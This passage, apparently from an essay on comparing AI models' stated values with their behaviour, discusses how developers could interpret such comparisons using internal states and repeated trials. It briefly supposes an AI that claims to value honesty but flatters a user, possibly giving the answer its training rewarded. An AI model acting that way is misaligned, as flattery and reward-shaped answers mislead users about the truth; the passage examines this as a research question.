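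None of these experiments directly compares a model's answers about human values with its behavior when acting on those values would require giving something up. Such a comparison would also need interpreting. If an AI says that it values honesty and then flatters a user, it may value honesty and have made a mistake, or it may have given the answer that its training rewarded. Developers can examine a model's internal states and rerun the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with the saver, but they would still have to make assumptions about which states count as values.
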